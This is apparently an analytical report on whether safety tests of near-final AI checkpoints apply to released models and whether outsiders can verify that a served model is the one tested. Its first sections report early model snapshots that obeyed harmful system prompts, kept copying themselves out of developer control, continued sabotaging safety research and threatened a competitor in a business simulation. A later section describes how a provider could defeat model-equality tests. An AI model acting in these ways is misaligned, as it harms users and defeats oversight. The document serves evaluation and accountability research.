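Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 compares early snapshots with the final model, which is close to an experiment on the effects of further training. The early snapshots often obeyed harmful system prompts. In simulated settings, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identities, looked for weapons-grade nuclear material and advised on attacks against infrastructure. One group of tests involved running deceptive services, such as a medical app that sells sham treatments. The early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied at a much lower rate, similar to that of earlier Claude models.

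Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other training changes. It doesn't believe the missing data were the only cause, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from restoring them. But the case shows that a developer's ordinary late training can turn a model that nearly always complies with a type of harmful request into one that rarely does. Refusal rates measured on an early snapshot would have been almost useless as a guide to the released model.

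More training didn't fix everything. Anthropic found that once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's control, it usually continued. Anthropic added training against this very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. The pre-training data also included about 150,000 published transcripts of an experiment on deceptive AI. As a result, early snapshots sometimes acted as if they were the AI in those transcripts. Training on a targeted dataset removed most of this behaviour but not all of it.

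There are similar results for Mythos Preview. In one test, Anthropic placed the model partway through a task in which it had apparently already taken small steps to undermine safety research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's card as reporting that an earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, a later one in 7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of cases. Unless Anthropic ran several hundred with each checkpoint, the fall from 12% to 7% could easily be due to chance.

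Andon Labs, an outside tester, also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview. In a business simulation, that version made a competitor dependent on its supplies and then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic expected the final model to behave at least modestly better, because it had done so in other internal tests. But those tests generally didn't combine several AI agents with long simulations, so they are weak evidence about this behaviour.

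Developers' own snapshots are better evidence for this question than experiments in which outside researchers fine-tune a model. Researchers usually choose a narrow dataset, often to find out whether they can cause a particular failure, and they may have to use a smaller or older model. A developer's last training steps combine many kinds of data and rewards, and are meant to improve the model. The outside experiments can show that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior, but they're a poor guide to how much a particular near-final checkpoint will change before release. The disadvantage of snapshots is that several things usually change at once, as they did for both Opus 4 and GPT-4o.

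### Which results are likely to hold

Factual knowledge appears to be one of the more stable properties, since o1 scored about the same on nuclear and radiological questions with and without its safety training. However, that comparison isn't between an earlier and a later checkpoint.

Performance on long tasks is more sensitive to small changes in a model, partly because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps, a model must complete all of them, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will finish 30% of its attempts. Raising its success rate per step to 98.4% would double that to 60%. Real attacks are less regular, but a little extra training in tool use or following instructions can still have a large effect on whether a model finishes a long task. This is a problem for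 the rule-outs in system cards, which increasingly depend on such tasks.

Refusals and scheming can change a great deal, but some measures of conduct don't. Anthropic checked the reasoning that Opus 4 produced during training for signs of deception and found them in 0.15% of outputs. The results were similar at earlier stages, when the model behaved more erratically. Even the change in scheming depended on how the model was tested, since Apollo found no significant change when it gave the model a nudge, but a large one when it didn't.

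The published comparisons probably exaggerate how much a typical model changes, because there's less reason to publish both results when a near-final checkpoint and the release perform almost identically. OpenAI reported the final o1-preview's scores where it saw a notable difference, and Apollo compared two versions of Opus 4 after the early one alarmed it. The direction of change is also hard to predict. Mythos Preview apparently became better at hacking, the released o3 scored lower on puzzles, the later Opus 4 schemed less, and GPT-4o became more sycophantic.

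None of these comparisons covers the tests that are hardest to repeat, such as human red teaming, persuasion studies with human raters and METR's experiments on cheating. They also include no paired result for how much a model helps a novice with biology, which OpenAI's High threshold depends on. A developer that says late training made no important difference to these properties is relying on its knowledge of the training rather than on a measurement.

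## When does a result on one version hold for another?

Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint for a dangerous ability, gets a low score, trains the model a little more and then releases it. The developer can conclude that the released model is also below the capability threshold if four premises are true:

1. The tested version scored below the threshold.
2. Better elicitation would have raised that score by only a limited amount.
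3. Changes after the test added only a limited amount.
4. The two amounts together are too small to take the score to the threshold.

As a formula, the condition for a rule-out is

**s + e + d < T**

where *s* is the tested score, *e* is the ability that the testers failed to elicit, *d* is the gain from later training and *T* is the threshold on the same test. The values of *e* and *d* should be the highest plausible ones, because a middling estimate would be too low about half the time.

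In an invented example, the capability threshold is 60, the checkpoint scores 45, and the testers estimate that better prompts and tools would have added at most 8 points. Later training must then add less than 7 points for the total to stay below the threshold. The developer can still rule out the capability if training adds 5 points, for a total of 58, but not if it adds 8, for a total of 61. Readers of a system card that gave only the score and the threshold would see a margin of 15 points, about twice the real one.

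*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommends that evaluators use the best available techniques for enhancing a model, which reduces *e*, and discusses leaving such a margin, or safety buffer, for what remains. A developer can also build a buffer into *T*. For example, the paper cites a 2023 Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model with an average success rate of 5% could therefore meet the threshold.

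Developers don't always explain how large their buffers are. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 25% for its account of how it allows for later enhancements. The policy mentions a "safety buffer", but the reviewers had to infer what it was meant to cover.

### Where simple addition fails

Chance affects the tested score. If the 45% in the example came from 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 53% (a one-sided 95% limit). Adding 8 points for elicitation gives 61%, which is over the threshold even without any gain from further training. Published error bars may not cover all of this uncertainty. For o3-mini, OpenAI calculated confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts while treating the set of questions as fixed, and it warned that this can understate the uncertainty when the set is very small.

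The gains from elicitation and training may also overlap. For example, testers might expect 8 points from fixing how the model calls its tools, and later training might fix the same problem. The formula would then count one improvement twice and overestimate the model's score, which is a safe error when the goal is to rule out a capability.

But two gains can also reinforce each other. Suppose a task requires the model to use its tools correctly, which it does 60% of the time, and to find a working plan, which it does 75% of the time. If these are independent, the model succeeds 45% of the time. Better elicitation alone would raise correct tool use to 70%, adding 7.5 points to the success rate. Later training alone would raise the rate of working plans to 86%, adding 6.6 points. Adding both gains to 45% gives 59.1%, just below the threshold, but a model with both improvements would succeed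 60.2% of the time.

The estimates also have to be about the same thing. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences don't automatically form a well-supported chain. For instance, a developer might show that better prompts add at most 8 points on hacking challenges, and that late training added at most 5 points on a coding benchmark. Both findings could be sound, but the coding result doesn't establish a limit on how much late training improved the model's hacking.

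Reynolds proposes checking each connection for differences in the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where any of these differ, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the result still holds.

Finally, a test threshold is only a proxy for the ability the developer is worried about, which is why OpenAI calls its thresholds for Astra "indicative". A model scoring 58 isn't meaningfully safer than one scoring 61. The formula is useful for finding which numbers are missing from an argument, but it shouldn't be used to decide a close case.

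### Why an early result supports caution more easily than reassurance

A high score on an earlier version needs much less supporting argument. Suppose the checkpoint scores 62 against the threshold of 60. The developer doesn't need to estimate *e*, since poor elicitation would only mean the checkpoint's true ability is higher. Leaving chance aside, the released model could be below the threshold only if later training reduced its ability by more than 2 points. Later training can reduce ability, as the released o3's lower scores on ARC Prize's puzzles show, but a cautious developer doesn't have to rule this out.

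Wrongly ruling in a capability is also easier to correct than wrongly ruling it out, because the developer can relax the unneeded safeguards after testing the final version. A developer who wrongly rules it out may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and can't undo whatever people have already done with it. Unnecessary safeguards do block legitimate work in fields like biology and security, so a rule-in from an old checkpoint should be provisional. It can still be very useful because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, earlier assessment helps developers plan their safeguards.

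One of Mowshowitz's objections to the o1 card rests on this asymmetry. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on the potential risk, but he pointed out that judging a model safe requires an upper bound. A lower bound above the threshold is enough for a rule-in, but if the bound is below the threshold, readers can conclude little about the model's safety until someone estimates how far its real ability might exceed the bound.

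### Claims about conduct and safeguards

The formula works best for capability and doesn't work well for propensity, because a small change in training can make a model more or less inclined to deceive, and testers have no way to find the highest rate at which it might do so. For example, late training roughly halved Claude Opus 4's scheming in one condition and made no significant difference in another.

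Developers can use an alarming result from an earlier checkpoint to decide what to test again before release, but it doesn't establish that the released model has the same problem. A reassuring result is weak evidence about the released model even if it comes from many thousands of conversations, because a larger sample only makes the estimated rate for the old version more precise.

Retesting can be misleading too if the developer used the same test to choose the release version. Suppose a developer compares ten candidates on a test of deception and releases the one with the lowest rate. Part of that candidate's advantage is probably luck, so its true rate is likely higher than the test showed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, therefore recommends evaluating a new version independently of the scores used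 to select it.

Safeguard claims depend on the configuration users get as well as on the weights. The survey also recommends testing an update in that configuration, including retained memory and tool-use rules, because these can change a system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

Comparing the two versions' overall refusal rates isn't enough. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

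*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* gives the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. Suppose both versions refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the new version answers 40 that the old one refused, and refuses 40 that the old one answered, the refusal rate is unchanged but *D* is 8%. The developer should look closely at the 40 requests that the new version now answers.

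A high value of *D* may reflect corrected mistakes in the new version, and a low value can hide a problem because *D* doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer. For example, if both versions answer a question about explosives but the new one gives much better instructions, *D* records no difference. *RADE* therefore recommends pairing *D* with a score for the answers and adding new test requests to the fixed set.

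Findings from successful attacks are easier to apply to the release version than findings from failed ones. If a recorded jailbreak still works on the release version, that proves the weakness is there, but if it fails, that shows only that this particular attack doesn't work.

### OpenAI's reasons for o1

OpenAI said the near-final o1's dangerous-capability results applied to the released model because the two shared a base model and differed only by incremental post-training. It wrote that the post-training improvements "included" better format and instruction following, so there may have been others.

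When two versions share a base model, the later one is unlikely to have much more factual knowledge. The shared base is much weaker evidence that their skills are similar, because post-training can also improve skill. The near-final and final versions of o1-preview presumably shared a base model, yet the final one was far better at repairing software.

Describing how a system was built can't replace measuring what it does. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised their legal research tools as hallucination-free because of how the tools worked. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

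Better format and instruction following could well have raised o1's scores on agentic tasks. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw in its own tests of o1 were likely spurious, often because the model misused its tools. For example, if a model failed 60% of its tasks and 70% of those failures were spurious, the spurious failures would make up 42% of all tasks. Late training that fixed a quarter of them would raise the model's score by 10.5 percentage points without improving its reasoning.

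The o1 card has further evidence that format mattered in OpenAI's own tests:

- For its tasks on acquiring resources, OpenAI used a simple harness that it had written for o1-preview and o1-mini. The harness picked Python commands out of the model's answer and ran them, so a badly formatted command could presumably ruin a good plan.
- On SWE-bench Verified, o1 had five tries at writing a patch, which is a set of changes to the software. If it never produced a valid patch, OpenAI counted the task as a failure.
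- In the hacking challenges, OpenAI found that o1 often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly.
- When OpenAI had models order DNA through a web browser, the smaller o1-mini had a success rate of 100% and o1 had 0%, with ten runs each. A refusal or a problem with the browser tool could explain this better than a lack of ability.

This makes OpenAI's second reason a poor argument against retesting, especially for hacking, where the company had blamed o1's deficit on weak instruction following. It does not prove that the released o1 would have scored much higher.

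The argument is stronger for some of the four risk ratings than for others. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for chemical and biological threats partly because creating such a threat requires hands-on laboratory skills that the model can't replace, and better formatting wouldn't change that. The Medium rating for persuasion is also fairly secure. Human raters found o1's arguments more persuasive than a random human reply about 80–90% of the time, short of the 95th percentile that OpenAI set as the threshold for "clear superhuman performance". Late training might have helped a little in one of the automated games, where the model breaks the rules if it says the secret word, but OpenAI didn't base its risk levels on that game.

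The Low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy are less secure, because they are based on the kinds of task that better tool use would help with. Eight weeks after o1's release, o3-mini became the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy, because of its performance in coding and research engineering. This suggests that OpenAI's models were getting close to the boundary between Low and Medium, though it doesn't show that o1 deserved a Medium rating. Outsiders can't calculate how close o1 was, because the card gives scores for the near-final version but no estimate of *e* or *d*, and no numerical value of *T* for these two categories.

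OpenAI's reasons were therefore probably good enough to justify releasing o1, which required only that no category was High, but they weren't good enough to confirm the two Low ratings. OpenAI could have checked these ratings with fairly little effort, since it already had the release version and had used it for the refusal and jailbreak tests. It also had time to do so before it published its explanation two weeks after the launch, since the Frontier Model Forum says developers can complete an assessment that uses mostly automated benchmarks within days.

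### A model far below the threshold

Developers can reasonably defend relying on a test of an earlier version if the model is far below a threshold, because a small change can't plausibly take it there. Suppose the checkpoint in the invented example had scored 15 instead of 45. Even if better elicitation could add 20 points, later training would have to add another 25 for the model to reach the threshold. Few developers would expect that from a little extra training in following formats, and repeating weeks of expert testing to rule it out would be a waste.

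The Frontier Model Forum argues that when a new model is far from a threshold, modest improvements over older models may be acceptable without an in-depth assessment, because even a significant measurement error wouldn't put the new model near the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify the safety of their systems, likewise treats dangerous-capability tests as strong evidence when there is a large margin. It requires that margin because changes after release, such as better scaffolds, can add abilities that the original test missed.

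This defence is convincing for small models and for larger ones that are less capable than models already available, like GPT-4.5. It is also somewhat convincing for Astra's biology results, such as the bat coronavirus test, where the helpful-only version's score left a margin of 0.30 to cover both any ability the test missed and any gains from late training.

However, a very low score doesn't always mean a model is far from the threshold. If a long task gives no partial credit, a model can score zero even when it is close to succeeding, as happened with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on AISI's Cooling Tower. Developers can judge the distance better with tasks that have graduated difficulty or give partial credit, and the Frontier Model Forum says some developers are exploring such tasks.

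The argument also gets weaker as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum warns that near a threshold, a small improvement on a benchmark could correspond to a meaningful increase in dangerous ability. *Safety Cases* rates the long-term prospects of arguments from inability as weak, because an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has already placed Astra at its highest level, so there is no margin left and OpenAI has to rely on safeguards. The results of safeguard tests are much harder to carry over from one version to another.

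### What a developer can offer as support

A developer can support a carry-over claim in four main ways, from weakest to strongest:

| Support | What readers learn about *d* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion that the earlier results still apply | Nothing beyond the developer's opinion | Readers can't examine the reasoning |
| Description of the changes | Which abilities might have grown | It may be incomplete, and it measures nothing |
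| Re-running the tests most sensitive to the changes | A measured change on those tests | Other abilities may have changed |
| Full re-testing of the release version | No estimate needed, because *s* now comes from the release version | Slow and costly where tests need people |

OpenAI's statement about o1 consisted of an assertion and a brief description. A more useful description would list the kinds of data and rewards used in the late training, its length, and what the developer expected it to improve. It would also have to identify both versions precisely, a criterion that *Silent Updates* (2026) uses to score developers' published safety evaluations.

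A record of accurate predictions would make a developer's estimate of *d* more credible. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, suggests that before training a model, developers predict its abilities at several stages, then compare those predictions with test results during training. If a developer's last twenty predictions were all within 3 points of the results, readers would have some reason to believe its claim that the final stage added no more than 5 points. The method is still a proposal, and *Certified Safe* calls for research into how reliable it is.

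Re-running a subset of the tests is often the best compromise, provided the developer chooses those the change is most likely to affect. After training in instruction following, the developer should repeat refusal tests and tasks that involve tools or strict formats. Scores on multiple-choice virology questions would probably change little. Because the subset contains the tasks most likely to have improved, its average gain will tend to overstate the gain on the full test. This is the safer direction for an error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

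A developer can also estimate the average gain by re-running a random subset of tasks on the release version. Suppose it re-runs 300 of 1,000 tasks, and the release version solves 18 that the checkpoint failed and fails 9 that the checkpoint solved, for a net gain of 3 points. Comparing the versions task by task gives a plausible upper limit of about 5.8 points for the gain, which is within the 7-point margin in the invented example. Comparing only the overall percentages would raise the limit to about 9.7 points, and the developer couldn't rule out the capability. Publishing results for each task would let outsiders make the more precise comparison.

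*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar division of effort for robots and other physical AI systems. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. But it is hard to know beforehand which changes are minor. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring whether they can assess a nearby snapshot and then use automated measures to verify that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. The Forum considers these techniques "not yet reliable", so developers make conservative assumptions about how much a model's abilities might change.

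Full re-testing removes *d* from the formula but leaves *e*. A developer that tests the released weights with a poor scaffold can still wrongly rule out a capability. If a developer only has time to repeat a weak test on the release or test a near-final version much more thoroughly, the thorough test may be more informative, especially if the developer also repeats a few automated tests on the release.

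Makers of biological medicines, such as proteins produced in living cells, have a similar problem when they change their manufacturing process after clinical trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005), also known as ICH Q5E, doesn't require the old and new products to be identical. They must be "highly similar", and the manufacturer must know enough to predict that any differences won't harm safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer compares the products against criteria set in advance, describes the two processes side by side, and chooses tests that can detect differences, since routine quality checks generally aren't enough. If doubts remain, it may need a bridging study, which provides the animal or human data needed to apply earlier results to the new product. It must also consider whether a series of small changes has added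 up to a large one. Small differences matter more for a drug with a narrow range of safe and effective doses, much as a small gain matters more for a model near a threshold. Even an improvement can mean that two products aren't comparable, so by this standard, better instruction following would have been a reason to investigate o1 further. The guideline relies on knowing how a protein's measurable properties affect patients, and AI developers have much less evidence connecting benchmark scores to real harm. But where that connection is unknown and the products differ, the guideline suggests considering additional animal or human studies, which would be an argument for more re-testing of AI models.

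## Can outsiders tell whether the served model is the one that was tested?

Outsiders generally can't tell whether the model a large developer serves is the one it tested. The developer knows which weights it tested and which it serves, but everyone else sees only the model's name, and the system behind that name can change without notice. Two audits in 2026 found no provider whose public documentation lets an outsider trace a model's answer back to a particular safety evaluation. Technical methods can make this possible, but the most reliable ones need the provider's cooperation.

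### How a served system changes after release

Businesses and researchers usually access a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. Each request names a model, and some of these names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Anthropic and Google also offer aliases that move to newer versions, and both document this.

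The weights can also stay the same while the rest of the system changes. A provider can rewrite the system prompt, adjust a filter or add a tool without changing the model's name. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, by default runs content filters on GPT-5 that OpenAI's API doesn't have, so Azure may block a request that OpenAI's API would answer.

In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-5" covered several models at launch, and a router chose among them for each question. OpenAI kept training this router on signals such as when users switched models. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller "mini" versions handled their remaining questions. The same question could therefore go to a different model later that day.

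Companies that host models sometimes quantize the weights, which means storing each number with less precision. This saves memory and money, usually with a small loss of quality. Of seven hosts in one of the 2026 audits, only Together AI published the precision it used for each model.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models change after launch. The Astra card's warning about scores for older models also appears in the cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI writes that it expects fewer harmful answers in actual use than in its standard tests for harmful content, because those tests leave out the filters. A later change to the filters could make the service more or less safe without making these published scores wrong.

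### An audit of nine developers and seven hosts

In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham of Pivotal Research and Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford examined how much of this outsiders can follow. They scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Azure and Replicate. The 29 questions on their main scorecard include whether customers can pin an exact version and whether a provider announces changes in a model's behaviour.

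One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but didn't independently rescore the providers. When every developer scored zero on a question, the rater searched for counterexamples, including in archived web pages.

| Feature | Developers that have it (of 9) |
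|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Published numerical safety results | 7 |
| An exact version that customers can pin, described in the documentation | 5 |
| A public list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot available through the API | 1 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

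Most of these developers publish substantial safety results, but the main thing missing is a link between those results and the served model. Only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot. It stated in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and its API names correspond to fixed snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards.

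A second rater might have scored some questions differently. The text also counts four developers that document changes in behaviour, while the code beside it counts three. I don't think these problems weaken the two main findings much, because a single counterexample would have overturned the zero, and the rater looked for one. But the audit covers only public information, so a developer may keep excellent internal records, or share them with a government institute, and still score zero. The result also isn't evidence that any developer secretly replaced a model.

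### Following GPT-5 from the system card to the API

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show where the chain of custody breaks. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the safety scores in OpenAI's card apply to the model that is answering the auditor's requests:

1. The auditor finds the scores in the card under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main".
2. The auditor looks for these models in the API and finds a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07".
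3. The auditor returns to the card to check whether this snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI doesn't say which snapshot it tested.
4. The auditor looks for the usage policy that applied to the tested model. OpenAI's policies cover its whole service, not particular snapshots.
5. The auditor considers repeating the tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service for competing products, which could discourage benchmarking.

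At step 3, the auditor can reasonably guess that the snapshot is the gpt-5-thinking that OpenAI launched. The date in the snapshot's name is the day OpenAI launched GPT-5 and published the card, and OpenAI writes in the card that the API gives direct access to the thinking model. But the auditor still can't tell which version produced each score, because OpenAI also used the name "gpt-5-thinking" for results from earlier checkpoints, such as the near-final version in its deception monitoring.

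OpenAI could fix step 3 with one sentence in the card that names the dated snapshot and lists the tests that used a different one. The auditor would still have to trust that requests for "gpt-5-2025-08-07" go to those weights, and that the system prompt and filters are the ones OpenAI tested. The API returns a model name with each answer, but OpenAI supplies that name.

### A second audit and its four probes

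A second group reached a similar conclusion in *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The researchers reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts. By their definition, a complete chain of custody requires a named version in the evaluation, an identifier for the served version in the API, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits the old claims. None of the 13 providers met all three requirements.

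The researchers also ran four small probes of deployed systems:

| Probe | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|
| Answers that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing | The model's training, a system prompt or a separate safety layer |
| DeepSeek V3 through different endpoints | A different snapshot, lower precision, or different prompts and filters |
| One deployment in different languages | Uneven safety training, or a filter that works better in some languages |
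| Repeated requests over 30 days, with randomness turned off | New weights, new software or different hardware |

They found that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the time, but they couldn't attribute these differences to a particular cause. (The causes in the table are my examples.) To find the cause, someone would have to change one part of the system at a time, and only the provider can do that.

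Even the 30-day probe can't distinguish a new model from an old one running on new hardware. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions, with randomness turned off, to several API services and to their own copies of two open models. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

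*The name is not the model*, a 2026 forum post, describes a model reached by two routes under one name. On one route, the model justified about a tenth of its refusals by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt. On the other, it never cited such a rule. A customer can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden part of the service added it.

Both audits found that none of the providers they examined has a complete public chain of custody. The audits used different criteria, which makes their agreement more convincing, but both relied on public documentation and their samples probably overlap. They therefore provide good evidence about what developers disclose but very little about how often the tested and served models differ.

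Unclear labels are a problem for AI test results in general. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published results and found that sources used different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

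### "Pro" versions without their own tests

A developer can also sell a more powerful version of a model without publishing separate safety tests for it. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the underlying model. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own results on the Preparedness Framework tests.

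The dispute returned in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticized this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). They had discovered the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. Pro did noticeably better, and they couldn't find any published safety tests to compare with their result.

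They later corrected part of their argument. The Pro products are probably the Thinking models with extra software that makes several attempts and combines them or picks the best, rather than separate models. One commenter suggested that if a model is safe even when a malicious user builds software around it, OpenAI regards any such addition as safe too.

That reasoning is sound only if OpenAI tested the underlying model with similar help. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. With eight independent attempts and perfect selection of the best one, the success rate rises to 83% with the same weights. Real attempts aren't fully independent and selection isn't perfect, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still take a model past a capability threshold. The Pro setting is a form of elicitation, so *e* in the rule-out formula has to be large enough to cover it.

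OpenAI treated this risk as real for GPT-5 when it tested gpt-5-thinking-pro separately in biology, though not in other areas. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but making more attempts per request could also affect the rate of harmful answers. If 2% of attempts produce a harmful answer and the software always selects a harmful answer when there is one, eight attempts would raise the rate to about 15%. This is a worst case, and OpenAI could check it with a small sample of harmful requests.

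For GPT-5.4 Pro, the public doesn't know whether OpenAI ran similar tests. Mahajan and his co-author thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters. They objected mainly to the precedent and to the lack of information about what the best available system could do. OpenAI did better with GPT-5.5 Pro, which the GPT-5.5 card covers.

### Dated names and content hashes

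Four methods could help outsiders link a test to a served model, but they prove different things:

| Method | What a match shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated name | The provider states that the version is the same | Outsiders have to trust the provider |
| Content hash | The files are identical | A host could display one hash and run other files |
| Statistical test | The sampled answers show no clear difference | It can miss small or deliberately hidden changes |
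| Attestation | Protected hardware loaded particular weights and software | It needs the provider's cooperation and covers only the parts it measures |

Dated names are better than aliases, but they don't guarantee that the whole system stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested this with six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. OpenAI's API returned a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings and collected 69,600 codes.

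Each dated name returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Even for the most stable name, the most common code appeared only 18.8% of the time. The experiment shows that customers can't use these codes to confirm that they are reaching the system someone tested. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights dozens of times, because the code may also reflect hardware or serving software, and OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what it covers. OpenAI now labels the feature as deprecated, and its newer API leaves it out.

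A content hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight in a model's file produces a different hash, and the hash doesn't reveal the weights. Replicate identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps older versions available, so a researcher can record the hash during a test and request the same version later. According to Abraham and Bucknall, none of the other 15 providers offered anything equivalent.

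Developers who keep their weights secret could publish hashes too. If OpenAI printed the hash of the tested weights in a system card, an inspector with access to its servers could later check whether it was serving the same file. Ordinary customers couldn't check, because they would see only the hash that OpenAI showed them. A hash also can't distinguish a trivial change from an important one. The near-final and released versions of o1 would have had different hashes even if the last training had changed the model very little.

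### Statistical tests of whether two models are the same

Outsiders can also compare two systems' answers directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same 25 prompts to both systems and collect an average of ten short answers per prompt from each. Their test compares the answers position by position. If answers from the same system are clearly more alike than answers from different systems, the two systems are probably different.

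With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text), so it typically missed a little under a quarter of the altered models. It was much worse at detecting one mild form of quantization. In summer 2024, the researchers used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. False alarms alone would have produced one or two. Each audit cost less than $1.

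The test can also detect small amounts of training. When Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 steps, so it could probably detect some of the post-training done between a near-final checkpoint and the release.

Organizations like METR could save a few hundred answers from the version they tested and compare them with answers from the released model, without access to either set of weights. A positive result would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, the system prompt or a filter, or whether the change affected safety. A negative result would make a large change less likely but wouldn't prove that the models were identical. Testers would also have to allow for false alarms, since a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of producing at least one in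 a year.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs more access, because the tester must have a reference copy of the model that they can fully inspect. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the reference copy, then ranks the API's answer among them by probability. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. Outsiders can run this test on open models like Llama but not on GPT-5 or Claude.

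*What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, by Kim and Lee, describes a method that needs only the probability that the served model assigned to each piece of text it produced. Across 182 model variants, the method separated descendants of a known model from similar models with an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it couldn't tell which descendant a provider was using. A near-final checkpoint and a release descend from the same base model, so the method would be little help in telling them apart.

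A dishonest provider can defeat most of these tests. Cai and colleagues found that when a provider replaced the model for only 20% of requests, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Against smaller quantized models, the test's power stayed below 20% even without this mixing. A provider could also recognize common test questions and send only those to the correct model. Statistical tests are therefore better at finding accidental or undisclosed changes than at catching a provider that is trying to hide one.

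### Attestation

Attestation deals with deliberate deception better. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the provider can't alter unnoticed while the model is running. When the model starts, the hardware measures the weights and software and signs the measurement. An evaluator could test the model this way, and the developer could print the measurement in the system card. If users also received a measurement with their answers, they could compare all three to check that the served model was the one tested.

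This protection may slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. Protection reduced the text produced per second by about 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with a single request. The wait for the first piece of text grew by 9% to 16%. These figures are encouraging, but a frontier model runs on many chips at once, which the experiment didn't test.

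Ristea and Mavroudis consider deployment the main obstacle, because providers would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing the signing keys. The method also fails if the provider controls every part of the attestation process. The record doesn't cover any filters or routing that run outside the sealed area.

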